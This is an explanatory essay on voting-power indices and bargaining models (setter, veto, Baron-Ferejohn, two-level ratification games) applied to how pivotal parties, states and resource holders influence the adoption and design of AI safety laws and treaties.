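# How pivotal actors shape AI safety regimes: influence over adoption and influence over design

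## What a pivotal actor is, and the two kinds of influence it can have

An AI safety regime is a law, treaty, export control or joint commitment meant to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such regimes usually need several parties to agree, and occasionally one small party holds a vote, signature or resource that decides whether the regime comes into force or works. That party is a pivotal actor. It may be a parliamentary group, a state, a governor or a company.

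Suppose three parties in a legislature hold 49, 48 and 3 of 100 seats, and a bill needs 51 votes. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can pass one together, so the party with 3 seats is decisive as often as the party with 49. Shapley and Shubik (1954) measure this kind of power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They consider every order in which the parties could come out in favour of a bill, one after another. The pivot in each order is the party whose support first brings the total to 51 or more, and a party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is the pivot. In this example the second party to support the bill is always the pivot. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third.

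A party with a third of the power may still have no influence over what a bill contains. Suppose the bill requires developers of the largest AI models to submit to outside testing. The party with 3 seats can decide whether the bill passes, but others may already have settled which models it covers, who does the testing and what follows a failed test, in drafts the small party never saw. An actor's influence over adoption is the difference it makes to whether the regime exists, and its influence over design is the difference it makes to what the regime contains.

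*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) offers a way to test for each kind of influence. It compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if a single actor had been different and everything else had stayed the same. To test for influence over adoption, one varies what the actor did and asks whether the regime would exist if the actor had withheld its consent. To test for influence over design, one varies what the actor wanted and asks whether the text would differ, and whether it would have moved as far as the actor's wishes did and in the same direction. An actor whose consent was necessary for the regime to exist can still have had no influence over its design.

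### Power to prevent and power to initiate

Influence over adoption itself has two sides, because stopping something is different from getting it done. The sociologist James Coleman separated them. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, looked at every possible set of supporters and counted each set once, without regard to the order in which they joined. With *n* members there are 2ⁿ such sets. Call the number of winning sets *w*, so that 2ⁿ − *w* sets lose. A member has a swing wherever a winning set would lose without it; call the number of its swings *h*. Then:

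Power to prevent action = *h* ÷ *w*

Power to initiate action = *h* ÷ (2ⁿ − *w*)

A member's power to prevent is the chance that it could stop a measure that has enough support to pass. Its power to initiate is the chance that it could rescue a measure that lacks enough support.

In the legislature of 49, 48 and 3, there are eight possible sets of parties, and four of them win: the three pairs and the full set. The small party has two swings, one with each partner, because the full set wins without it. Its power to prevent and its power to initiate are therefore both 2/4, as are those of the other two parties. Under unanimity, only the full set wins and every member has one swing, so the power to prevent is 1 and the power to initiate is 1/7. Coleman also considered actions that any single member can set off, such as raising a fire alarm or polluting a shared stream, for which the power to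 prevent is 1/7 and the power to initiate is 1.

| Rule for three members | Winning sets | Losing sets | Swings each | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two suffice (49-48-3) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All must agree | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Any one suffices | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |

A veto is the right to block a decision alone, without the right to impose another. In the middle row, where every member has a veto, each can block any decision but can do little to bring one about, because the others can block it too. This imbalance grows quickly with the number of members. Among ten members under unanimity, each member's power to initiate falls to 1 in 1,023. Coleman judged that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that its later enlargement weakened its power to act further.

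In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, Leech (2002) found the same pattern in the International Monetary Fund, where some major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. At that level, the United States has total power to prevent action and close to no power to initiate it. John Maynard Keynes predicted this in 1943, when the United States was due to hold about a third of the votes and wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions. He wrote that the rule would reduce American power to make changes as much as it would increase American power to block them.

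The power to initiate is different from influence over design. Both of Coleman's indices measure members' ability to stop or carry a finished proposal. As Leech explains, Coleman assumed that the consequences of an action are fixed for every member before the vote and that nobody can bargain over them. He therefore rejected the Shapley-Shubik index, which treats a vote as a contest over a prize that the winners divide. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, turn this disagreement into a general distinction between power as influence over whether a bill passes and power as an expected share of a prize. The two kinds of measure differ even for three equal members. Any share-of-the-prize index must give each member one third under every voting rule, while the chance that a member is decisive, which the statistician Lionel Penrose proposed as a measure in 1946, is one half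 under majority rule and one quarter under unanimity.

Neither notion accounts for the wording of a text. A share of a prize is closer to what the small party might receive for its votes, such as ministries. Even there, Gamson's law, the regularity that coalition partners receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they bring, suggests that being decisive one time in three does not get a party a third of the posts.

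### What the counts leave out

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, as quoted by Napel and Widgrén, complained that "power indices exclude variables that ought to be in a political analysis", namely preferences, institutions and strategies. Felsenthal and Machover largely concede this about actual power. Diplomatic skill, political weight and how strongly a state holds its view all affect a real decision, and an index computed from the voting rule alone includes none of them. But Felsenthal and Machover argue that the designer of a constitution can use the indices to see how much power the rule itself gives each voter, and that they provide a benchmark against which to measure everything else. That seems right, and it also means that an index of one third is very weak evidence about what a small party got into a particular bill.

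Preferences alone can give the three parties unequal influence. If their preferred positions lie on a line from lax to strict regulation, and any of them can make proposals under simple majority rule, the outcome is the middle party's position, as Napel and Widgrén show. If the party with 3 seats is in the middle, the text matches its preferred position and shifts when that position shifts. If it is at either end, a small shift in its position doesn't affect the text. Its Shapley-Shubik index is one third in both cases.

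That example lets everyone make proposals, but many real procedures do not. The proposer is the actor that writes the text the others vote on. Under a closed rule, the others can only accept or reject the text, while an open rule also lets them amend it. The status quo is what happens if the actors reach no agreement, which may be an old law or no law. An actor's acceptance range is the set of texts it likes at least as much as the status quo.

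Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, give a simple example in which two parties negotiate over a number. The proposer's ideal is 1, the other party's is 2, and the status quo is 2.5. Each party cares only about how close the result is to its ideal. The other party will accept anything from 1.5 to 2.5, since 1.5 is as far from its ideal as the status quo is. Under a closed rule, the proposer offers 1.5 and the other party accepts. The other party is no better off than under the status quo, but it has kept the result half a point away from what the proposer would have chosen alone. An actor can therefore influence design without gaining from it.

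In the same case, the result of the design test depends on how large a change of wishes we imagine. Napel and Widgrén mostly use very small changes. Such a change in the proposer's wishes leaves the offer at 1.5, so on their measure the proposer has no influence, which is hard to believe of the actor that wrote the text. Görlach and Motz instead give each actor the other's wishes in turn. The text would have been 2 if the proposer had wanted 2, and 1 if the other party had wanted 1. Either change moves the text by half a point. Complete control would have moved it by a whole point, so each party scores one half. This version is easier to use for historical cases, because it means comparing the actual text with the one the proposer would have written if the pivotal actor had agreed with it about everything.

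Napel and Widgrén also calculate average influence over a text when a proposer makes a closed offer to five voters and needs four of them to accept. Everyone's ideal point is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. Moving the proposer's ideal point by one unit moves the text by 0.625 units on average, against 0.15 for any given voter. The voter figure is low because each voter constrains the offer in only 7.5 per cent of cases. In those cases, the text moves by two units for each unit the voter's ideal point moves.

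A proposer that lacks the consent it needs can leave the text unchanged and offer a side payment, which is money or a favour on another matter given in return for consent. A state that signs an AI treaty in exchange for a trade concession has influenced the treaty's adoption but not its text.

### Influence and luck

An actor may get the final text it wanted without having influenced it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined "luck" as the probability of getting what you want without trying and "decisiveness" as the increase in that probability that comes from trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but not necessarily more powerful.

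From 1958, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union, but it could never change the result. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with 12 needed to pass a measure. Luxembourg could tip the result only if the others mustered exactly 11 votes, and no combination of fours and twos makes 11. Yet Felsenthal and Machover count Luxembourg on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible ways the six members could vote, which is the success rate an actor with no influence should expect. Penrose's measure corrects for this by doubling the success rate and subtracting one, which gives Luxembourg a score of zero.

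Correcting for luck is harder when the outcome is a negotiated text rather than a yes-or-no vote. Görlach and Motz imagine an alliance of a hawkish, a dovish and a moderate country that settles on the moderate country's preferred policy. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have split the difference while it did nothing. The outcome is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to know what the alliance would have done if the moderate country had been hawkish.

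Lukes and Haglund distrust the whole distinction. They are responding to the political scientist Keith Dowding, who calls some groups, including capitalists, "systematically lucky" because society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that chance is not a plausible explanation when interests and outcomes coincide year after year. They argue that politicians adjust in advance to what business will do, and that the arrangements that make them adjust are themselves political choices. This is a sound objection in the case of pivotal actors. A drafter who knows that a state will refuse a certain clause may never write it, and the state then appears to have been lucky because it said nothing. The design test can detect this influence if one asks how the text would have differed had the state wanted something else, and not only had it acted differently.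 The test does not address the deeper part of their objection, which is that powerful actors also shape what others come to want.

### A vote, a ratification, a scarce resource

Actors become pivotal to AI safety regimes in three ways, and a refusal has a different result in each. When an actor with a vote or veto refuses, such as a party, a senator or a governor, the existing law stays in place. When a state refuses to ratify a treaty (formally consent to be bound by it), the result depends largely on the entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of ratifications the treaty needs before it binds anyone. A threshold that names particular states can make each of them indispensable, while a low threshold lets the others proceed without the state that refuses.

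An actor that controls a scarce resource can be pivotal without a vote. If one country's firms are the only suppliers of a machine needed to make advanced chips, other countries can adopt an export control on that machine, but the control can still fail if that country keeps selling. The power indices do not measure this influence, because the country may have no vote in the body that adopts the control. Many of the states that could hold this position are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have weight in the AI economy or in diplomacy. How firmly such a state can refuse depends on how long the others would need to find or build a substitute.

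## Bargaining models: what a decisive vote can obtain

How much a pivotal actor can get for its consent depends on the bargaining procedure. Bargaining models specify who may propose and when, and what each actor wants, then predict what the actors will do if they all look ahead. If one actor makes a single final offer on a policy, the actor whose consent it needs may gain nothing, but a member with a veto can expect more than four fifths of a sum of money that three members divide over many rounds.

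### One final offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, had local votes on school budgets in mind. A superintendent or school board proposed a level of spending, and residents voted yes or no. If they voted no, spending fell back to a level set by law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal argued that the median voter could not insist on the budget they wanted, because only the board could propose one and it wanted to spend as much as possible. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting would produce the median voter's preferred budget.

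The model carries over to an AI safety regime if we measure strictness on a line from 0 (no regime) to 100 (the strictest possible). Suppose the status quo is *q* and the proposer's ideal is 80. The proposer needs the consent of one pivotal actor (the pivot), whose ideal is *p*. Each cares only about how far the result is from its own ideal, and each knows the other's ideal. The proposer makes one offer under a closed rule.

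If *q* is below *p*, the pivot accepts any text from *q* to 2*p* − *q*, which is as far above *p* as *q* is below it. The proposer chooses the text in that range closest to 80.

Suppose there is no regime yet, so *q* is 0, and the pivot's ideal is 30. The pivot accepts anything up to 60, because 60 is 30 points too strict for it and having no regime is 30 points too lax. The proposer therefore offers 60. As in Görlach and Motz's example, the pivot gains nothing but keeps the text away from the proposer's ideal, here by 20 points.

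If the pivot's ideal is instead 45, it accepts anything up to 90, so the proposer writes 80, as it would if it needed nobody's consent. The pivot still gains 10 points, because it ends up 35 from its ideal instead of 45. A pivot that wants a regime more therefore has less influence over its design. With no regime in place, the text moves two points for every point the pivot's ideal moves, until that ideal reaches 40. Beyond 40, the text stays at 80.

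The outcome depends on the status quo as well as the pivot's ideal. If a weak law at 20 already exists and the pivot's ideal is 30, the pivot's acceptance range shrinks to 20–40 and the proposer sets the text at 40. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, as long as the status quo is below what the median voter wants, a lower status quo never leads to a smaller approved budget and may lead to a larger one. They drew the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that voters can be better off if the board may levy some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. In the AI example, the pivot ends up 30 points from its ideal when there is no law, but only 10 points away when the proposer has already imposed a law at 20 without its consent.

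If the existing law is at 50 and the pivot's ideal is 30, the pivot accepts only texts between 10 and 50. The proposer wants something stricter than 50, so the pivot would reject any text the proposer prefers to the existing law, and the law stays as it is.

Political scientists used the model to study the American presidential veto, and *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the work that followed. The veto usually blocks a bill. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) counts 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, of which Congress overrode 104. Yet in the model, a president whose objections force Congress to change a bill still ends up no better off than under the old law, and McCarty and Poole conclude that the veto itself gives little influence over legislation. When they fitted the model to bills from 1961 to 1986, they found strong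 support for its basic structure but rejected several of its predictions.

Rosenthal himself later warned, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Predicting an outcome requires specifying what the proposer and the voters want, the rules, how far ahead the voters look and what everyone knows. Changing any one of these can change the resulting text.

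### Amendments, payments and substitutes

The rules make the largest difference. Suppose the pivot can amend the proposal and has the last word on amendments, so the proposer can only accept or reject the amended text. The pivot sets the text at 30, its own ideal, and the proposer accepts because 30 is closer to its ideal of 80 than either no regime or a law at 20. The pivot now makes the final offer and the proposer has the veto, so the pivot can choose the text instead of only limiting how far it goes.

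In the Romer-Rosenthal model, the right to block decisions does not let its holder impose them as long as somebody else writes the text. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari 2021) recounts that delegates of smaller countries at the San Francisco conference of 1945 feared that the great powers' right to block decisions in the United Nations would in practice let them impose decisions.

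Many real procedures fall between the closed and the open rule. McCarty and Poole consider a case in which the president sends Congress a draft that Congress can change only within limits. If the pivot drafts a regime at 30 and the proposer can move it by at most 10 points, the result is 40 instead of 60. A pivot that expected the change could draft 20 and end up with 30. Writing the first draft can therefore be worth more than the veto, even when others may change it.

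A side payment works in the opposite direction. With no regime in place and an ideal of 30, the pivot would be 50 points from a text of 80, against 30 from the status quo. A payment worth 20 points to the pivot makes up the difference, so the text moves from 60 to 80. The proposer gains 20 points from that move, so it will offer the payment only if it gives up less than 20 points in doing so. A favour that is easy for the proposer to grant but valuable to the pivot works best.

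A change of detail can serve the same purpose. Suppose an exemption for the pivot's universities is worth 20 points to the pivot and takes only 2 points from the proposer. The proposer will write the exemption into the regime and leave everything else at 80. The pivot then influences the design, but only in the part that matters least to the proposer.

Substitutes weaken the pivot further. If the proposer needs the consent of only one of two actors, with ideals of 30 and 45, it seeks the consent of the actor at 45 and proposes a text at 80. The actor at 30 then gets a text 50 points from its ideal, which is worse for it than no regime. The result depends on how much the substitute will accept. If both actors had an ideal of 30, the text would be at 60 whichever one the proposer approached.

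| Case (proposer's ideal: 80) | Text | Effect on the pivot, compared with the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 30, *q* = 0 | 60 | No gain |
| *p* = 45, *q* = 0 | 80 | Gains 10 |
| *p* = 30, *q* = 20 | 40 | No gain |
| *p* = 30, *q* = 0, pivot has the last amendment | 30 | Gains 30 |
| *p* = 30, *q* = 20, pivot has the last amendment | 30 | Gains 10 |
| *p* = 30, *q* = 0, with a payment worth 20 | 80 | Loses 20 on the text and gets 20 back |
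| Either *p* = 30 or *p* = 45 will do, *q* = 0 | 80 | The actor at 30 loses 20; the actor at 45 gains 10 |

### Dividing a sum of money

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of a different problem, in which the members of a legislature divide a fixed sum among themselves. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) explains the model clearly. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the members vote on it immediately. If it fails, a new random draw selects the next proposer. Each failure multiplies the value of the sum by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so when δ is close to 1, delay reduces its value only slightly.

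When three members have equal chances of proposing a division and any two can pass it, each expects a third of the sum before the first draw. If a proposal fails, each expects a third of what is left, or δ/3, so a member will vote yes for that amount. The proposer needs one other vote, so it gives δ/3 to one member and nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − δ/3. At δ = 0.95, the three shares are about 0.68, 0.32 and 0. With *n* members and *q* votes required (*q* here is a number of votes, not the status quo), the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)δ/*n*.

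These figures assume that members behave the same way in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. Theorists concentrate on equilibria of this kind because, if members can reward and punish one another for past behavior, almost any division can be an equilibrium once the legislature is large enough and its members patient enough.

The parties with 49, 48 and 3 seats fit this example if each is equally likely to propose. The small party then expects a third of the money, in line with its Shapley-Shubik index. But it gets the largest share when it proposes and may get nothing when it doesn't. Even a member whose vote is never decisive, such as Luxembourg in 1958, benefits from the right to propose. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, report that the Baron-Ferejohn model gives Luxembourg 4.8 per cent of the sum, because it would sometimes propose the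 division.

### Adding a veto player

Winter (1996), in *Voting and vetoing*, added members whose consent every agreement needs. In the simplest case, one of three members has a veto, and a division passes with the votes of the veto player and one other member. All three are equally likely to propose a division. Drouvelis and colleagues derive the shares as follows.

Let *v* be the share the veto player expects before a proposer is chosen at random, and *w* the share each of the other two expects. The three players agree in the first round and divide the whole sum, so *v* + 2*w* = 1.

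One time in three the veto player proposes. It buys one vote at the lowest price that member will accept, δ*w*, and keeps 1 − δ*w*. Two times in three another member proposes. That member has to buy the veto player's vote, which costs δ*v*. The veto player's expected share is therefore:

*v* = ⅓(1 − δ*w*) + ⅔δ*v*

Replacing *w* with (1 − *v*)/2 and multiplying by 6 gives 6*v* = 2 − δ + 5δ*v*, and so:

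*v* = (2 − δ) ÷ (6 − 5δ)

*w* = 2(1 − δ) ÷ (6 − 5δ)

If a failed proposal shrinks the sum by 5 per cent, δ is 0.95, and the veto player expects a share of 0.84 and each of the others 0.08. If it shrinks the sum by half, δ is 0.5, and the veto player expects 0.43 and each of the others 0.29. Sung (2007), in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, used these two rates of loss to represent non-urgent and urgent committees respectively. As the loss from delay falls towards zero, the veto player's share approaches the whole sum, because every agreement needs its vote, while it can always choose whichever of the other two will accept less.

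Urgency affects the veto player's share most when another member makes the proposal. At δ = 0.95, the veto player then gets about 0.80 of the sum. At δ = 0.5, it gets only 0.21 and the proposer keeps 0.79. A veto player that needs a quick agreement is therefore in a much weaker position than an ordinary member who makes the proposal.

A deadline has a similar effect even when the sum doesn't shrink. Drouvelis and colleagues calculate each member's expected share of 120 points when the members have a limited number of rounds and get nothing if they don't agree by the last one. With one round left, the veto player expects 40 points, the same as everyone else. With two rounds left it expects about 53, and with twenty left it expects 118.

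They also show that adding one weak member can break a veto. The veto player in their example has 3 votes, the other two have 2 each, and a division needs 5 votes to pass. Adding a fourth member with a single vote lets the others reach 5 without the former veto player, whose expected share at the start of twenty rounds falls from 118 points to 44.75, although it still has 3 votes. The newcomer expects only 14.5 points. As in the policy case, the outcome depends on whether the others have an alternative, even a weak one.

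### Why the models disagree

The pivot at 30 and Winter's patient veto player can each block any agreement, but the pivot gains nothing and the veto player takes nearly everything. Much of the difference comes from what follows a refusal. In the Romer-Rosenthal model, bargaining ends and the status quo stays in place, while in the Baron-Ferejohn model there is another round, and the member who refused may be the next to propose. If δ is 0, a refusal destroys the entire sum, so Winter's veto player will accept an offer of zero from another proposer. Its expected share is then one third, all from its own chance of proposing.

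The chance to propose also helps the pivot when the bargaining is over policy. Let the pivot's ideal be 30 and the status quo 0, and suppose that after a refusal a coin toss decides which side makes one last offer. The proposer would offer 60 and the pivot would offer 30, so a pivot that refuses ends up 15 points from its ideal on average. If delay does it no harm, it will now refuse any text above 45. Extra rounds would not help if the same proposer made every offer, because the pivot could expect only another 60.

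A single proposer can do better with many rounds than with a single offer, unless somebody has a veto. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each voted on against whatever the last vote left in place. The agenda setter gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the series began. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), shows that when benefits are being divided, this holds under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, given enough rounds. By its formula, three rounds are enough for 100 voters who decide by 51 votes. Even a veto that brings its holder no gain can protect it from losing what it has, a protection that a party decisive only in some majorities lacks.

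The models also disagree because they differ in what is being bargained over. Members who divide money can leave somebody out, so Winter's veto player can set the other two against each other and pay only one of them. A policy, however, applies to every member. If the text moves from 60 to 50, the pivot with an ideal of 30 gains 10 points and the proposer loses 10, and neither can pass the difference to a third party. Some parts of an AI safety regime resemble money, such as a research fund or the location of a new agency, but the model size above which developers must allow outside testing is a policy all members share.

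A pivotal actor that owes its influence to its central position may lose that influence when side payments become possible. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a model by Matthew Jackson and Boaz Moselle in which three legislators choose a policy and can also divide a budget. In the version that experimenters later used, the legislators adopt the middle one's preferred policy when there is no money to divide. When there is money, the two legislators at the extremes can sometimes form a majority without the middle one, and the average policy shifts towards one of the extremes.

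The two models also differ in who loses from delay or disagreement. Winter's members get nothing until they agree, so they all lose by waiting. In the other model, a pivot content with the present law loses little by refusing, however urgent the matter is for the proposer. Both models assume one agreement settles the matter. Nunnari instead studies committees in which each decision becomes the next status quo, and finds an equilibrium in which a veto player gradually takes almost everything.

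Amendment rules also have different effects. In the policy example, the last amendment gives the pivot its ideal. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, an open rule lets a randomly chosen member other than the proposer either endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or amend it. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, find that the proposer typically makes generous offers to some but not all of the other members. If one of those left out is chosen, that member will amend the proposal and cause a delay. The proposer has to share its advantage with whoever endorses the proposal, and all members may expect less than they would under a closed rule. An open rule is therefore certain to help a pivotal actor only if that actor gets to make the amendment.

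### When the pivot's limit is uncertain

So far the proposer has known exactly what the pivot will accept, but in real negotiations a pivot can exaggerate its reluctance. McCarty and Poole explain the effect of this with a model by the economist Steven Matthews, in which a president can make a speech before Congress writes a bill. The speech carries no penalty and doesn't commit the president to anything.

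Suppose there is no regime, the proposer's ideal is again 80, and the pivot's ideal may be 75, 30 or 20. If the proposer knew which, it would offer 80, 60 or 40 respectively. A pivot at 75 has no reason to hide its ideal, because it prefers 80 to 60 or 40. A pivot at 30 would pretend to be at 20, because an offer of 40 is only 10 points from its ideal, while 60 is 30 points away. A pivot at 20 can do no better than 40. The pivot can therefore convey only whether it will accept the proposer's ideal, and pivots at 30 and 20 both threaten to reject it.

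After a threat, the proposer must choose between offering 40, which is certain to pass, and 60, which a pivot at 20 will reject. Offering 60 is worth the risk only if the chance that the pivot's ideal is 30 is greater than two thirds. If the chance is lower, the proposer offers 40, and a pivot at 30 gets a text 20 points closer to its ideal than if the proposer had known that ideal. If the chance is higher, the proposer offers 60, and when the pivot's ideal is actually 20, there is no regime, although both sides would have accepted 40.

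This qualifies the finding that an eager pivot has no effect on the text. A pivot at 45 would accept 80 if it had to, but it prefers both 60 and 40, so it too will threaten to refuse. It can get a softer text as long as the proposer believes the pivot's ideal may be below 45.

A pivot can also make a threat that it would be hurt by abandoning. McCarty and Poole describe a theory in which a president publicly promises to veto any departure from his own proposal and loses standing with voters if he breaks the promise. Suppose a pivot at 30 announces that it will reject anything stricter than 30, and that it would lose 10 points by backing down. It will now accept at most 50, because a text at 50 plus the 10-point loss is as bad for it as no regime. If it would lose 30 points by backing down, it accepts only 30 and has in effect chosen the text. McCarty and Poole compare this with Bill Clinton's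 threat, made in a speech, to veto any health bill without universal coverage. They add that such a threat works only if voters broadly agree with the president, since otherwise they have no reason to punish him for compromising.

Reputation can substitute for a public promise. In another model, by McCarty, a president vetoes bills early in his term to make his preferences seem closer to the status quo than they are. Congress foresees this and accommodates him at first, then does so less and less as his term nears its end and he has fewer future bills to influence.

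If the proposer can make several offers, it learns something from each refusal. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that when both sides are patient, the veto player's private information can cancel most of the proposer's power. The proposer can't promise not to soften its next offer, so the veto player waits. But they also find equilibria in which the proposer does as well as if it could make that promise, by starting with an offer that only the most reluctant veto players will accept. A pivot at 75, for instance, would refuse a text of 40 in the hope of something near 80, and its refusal would reveal how strict a regime it wanted. Private information therefore doesn't guarantee the pivot a better text.

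A pivot may also be unsure of its own interests, which is fairly likely when the subject is the danger of a new technology. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) analyses a veto player that doesn't know its ideal text and whose loss grows with the square of the distance between that ideal and the text adopted. If the status quo is 0, it accepts any text up to twice its expected ideal. Evidence that raised the expected ideal from 30 to 40 would raise the strictest acceptable text from 60 to 80. A proposer that controlled the evidence could get its own ideal text accepted without offering an amendment or a payment.

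The pivot may have the opposite problem if it can't judge what the text would do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately knows which policies are workable and proposes one. The responder has some chance of understanding the proposal and otherwise must vote without understanding it. If the responder always approved proposals it didn't understand, the proposer would too often pick policies that benefited only itself. If it always refused them, the proposer would offer only policies that benefited both, and refusing would be a mistake. In equilibrium, the uninformed responder therefore approves some of the time.

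In their main example there are eight workable policies, each with an 86 per cent chance of benefiting both sides, and the responder understands the proposal one time in four. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time, but a responder who doesn't understand the proposal approves it only 17 per cent of the time. The two sides reach agreement about a third of the time. Both would do better if the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both, and both can also do better when the responder is more likely to understand the proposal.

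Ali, Mihm and Siga apply this to the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Senators objected that Woodrow Wilson had negotiated it without consulting them, and critics suspected that its collective security clause was meant to take power from Congress. Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that senators might have been less suspicious of Wilson's intentions if he had involved them in the design. On this account, a proposer may have reason to involve a pivotal actor in the drafting even when the actor would gain from the text as it stands.

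## Treaty models: ratification, thresholds and going ahead without the holdout

A government that negotiates a treaty usually needs approval at home before the treaty binds it, as Wilson needed the Senate's. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, calls such negotiations two-level games. Governments first bargain with one another over a text, and then each legislature decides whether to accept it. Putnam's "ratification" also covers informal consent, such as that of unions able to wreck an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Because every party must ratify the same text, legislators in effect vote under a closed rule, where any change they make counts as a rejection unless all the other parties approve it.

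Putnam calls the set of texts a legislature would ratify its win-set, which is an acceptance range for a group. As in the Romer-Rosenthal model, the range is narrow when legislators lose little by having no agreement. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they make.

### A reluctant parliament as a bargaining advantage

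A narrow range of agreements that could be ratified at home can help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede. A government with a hard-to-please parliament can tell the other side that it would like to agree but could never get the text ratified. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Putnam cites the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, in which the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the text acceptable.

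Suppose there is no AI safety regime yet, and a foreign state with an ideal of 80 proposes a treaty to a government with an ideal of 45. If only the government had to agree, the foreign state would propose 80, as in the earlier example. But if the government's parliament must also agree and has an ideal of 30, the foreign state has to lower its proposal to 60. That leaves the government 15 points from its ideal instead of 35. The parliament's veto therefore helps the government, which wanted a stricter treaty than the parliament did, while the parliament ends up no better off than with no regime.

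A more reluctant parliament helps the government only up to a point, and the foreign state may also have a limit on what it will accept. In the last column below, signing lowers the foreign state's payoff by 50 points regardless of the treaty's terms, perhaps because it would have to admit inspectors to its laboratories. It therefore prefers no treaty to any text below 50.

| Parliament's ideal | Strictest text it ratifies | Text if signing costs the foreign state nothing | Government's distance from its ideal | Text if signing costs the foreign state 50 |
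|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote needed | – | 80 | 35 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| 22.5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | No treaty |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 | No treaty |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 41 | No treaty |

If the foreign state loses nothing by signing, a government whose parliament is at 22.5 gets exactly the text it wants, while one whose parliament is at 2 ends up worse off than if it had needed no vote. If the foreign state loses 50 points by signing, a parliament at 22.5 prevents any treaty, even though both governments would prefer a text at 60 to no treaty. In Putnam's account, too, shrinking one side's win-set first improves that side's deal, then produces deadlock once the two win-sets no longer overlap.

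Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, confirm with a formal model that the conjecture holds only when the legislature is not too hawkish. In their model, if an election intervenes and the government can't predict exactly what the legislature will accept, sharper divisions between the two make ratification more likely to fail and weaken the government's influence over the foreign country instead of strengthening it.

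Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks its promise because it cannot get the agreement ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing imports for customs duty, but Congress refused to ratify the change. A foreign government that fears this may ask for proof that the other side can win ratification before conceding anything. It may also insist that the negotiator secure some room for compromise at home before the talks begin, which removes much of the bargaining advantage that a reluctant parliament gives.

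### Whose parliament, and whose gain

Both governments may need their parliaments to ratify a treaty. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that if one government faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first does better than if neither were constrained, and the second does worse. When the negotiators lack full information, however, the result can be the opposite of Schelling's conjecture that domestic constraints help a negotiator, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had needed ratification.

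The effect of the constraint also depends on whose voters the reluctant legislators represent. In a second model, Tarar (2005, *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*) finds that a nationally elected president gains from the constraint, while a government can lose when the constraint comes from constituencies other than its own. This can happen in a coalition or minority government whose parties have opposing voters. The party with 49 seats that depends on the party with 3 may therefore be unable to use its partner's reluctance to get a better treaty for itself. One likely reason is that concessions from abroad have to satisfy the partner's voters first.

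In most of these models, the ratifier decides once, on a finished text. A parliament that prefers every likely text to the status quo then has no effect, since it will approve whatever it gets. In Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification*, by contrast, two negotiators take turns making offers, and any offer they agree on goes to a ratifier. If the ratifier refuses, the negotiators resume, so it may reject an acceptable text in the hope of a better one. Even when the status quo is bad for everyone, needing ratification then helps a negotiator in a wide class of cases. The exceptions are extreme cases in which the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

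Humphreys's result depends on whether a refusal reopens the talks. If a small state rejects a treaty with fifty others, the others may be unwilling to renegotiate for its sake.

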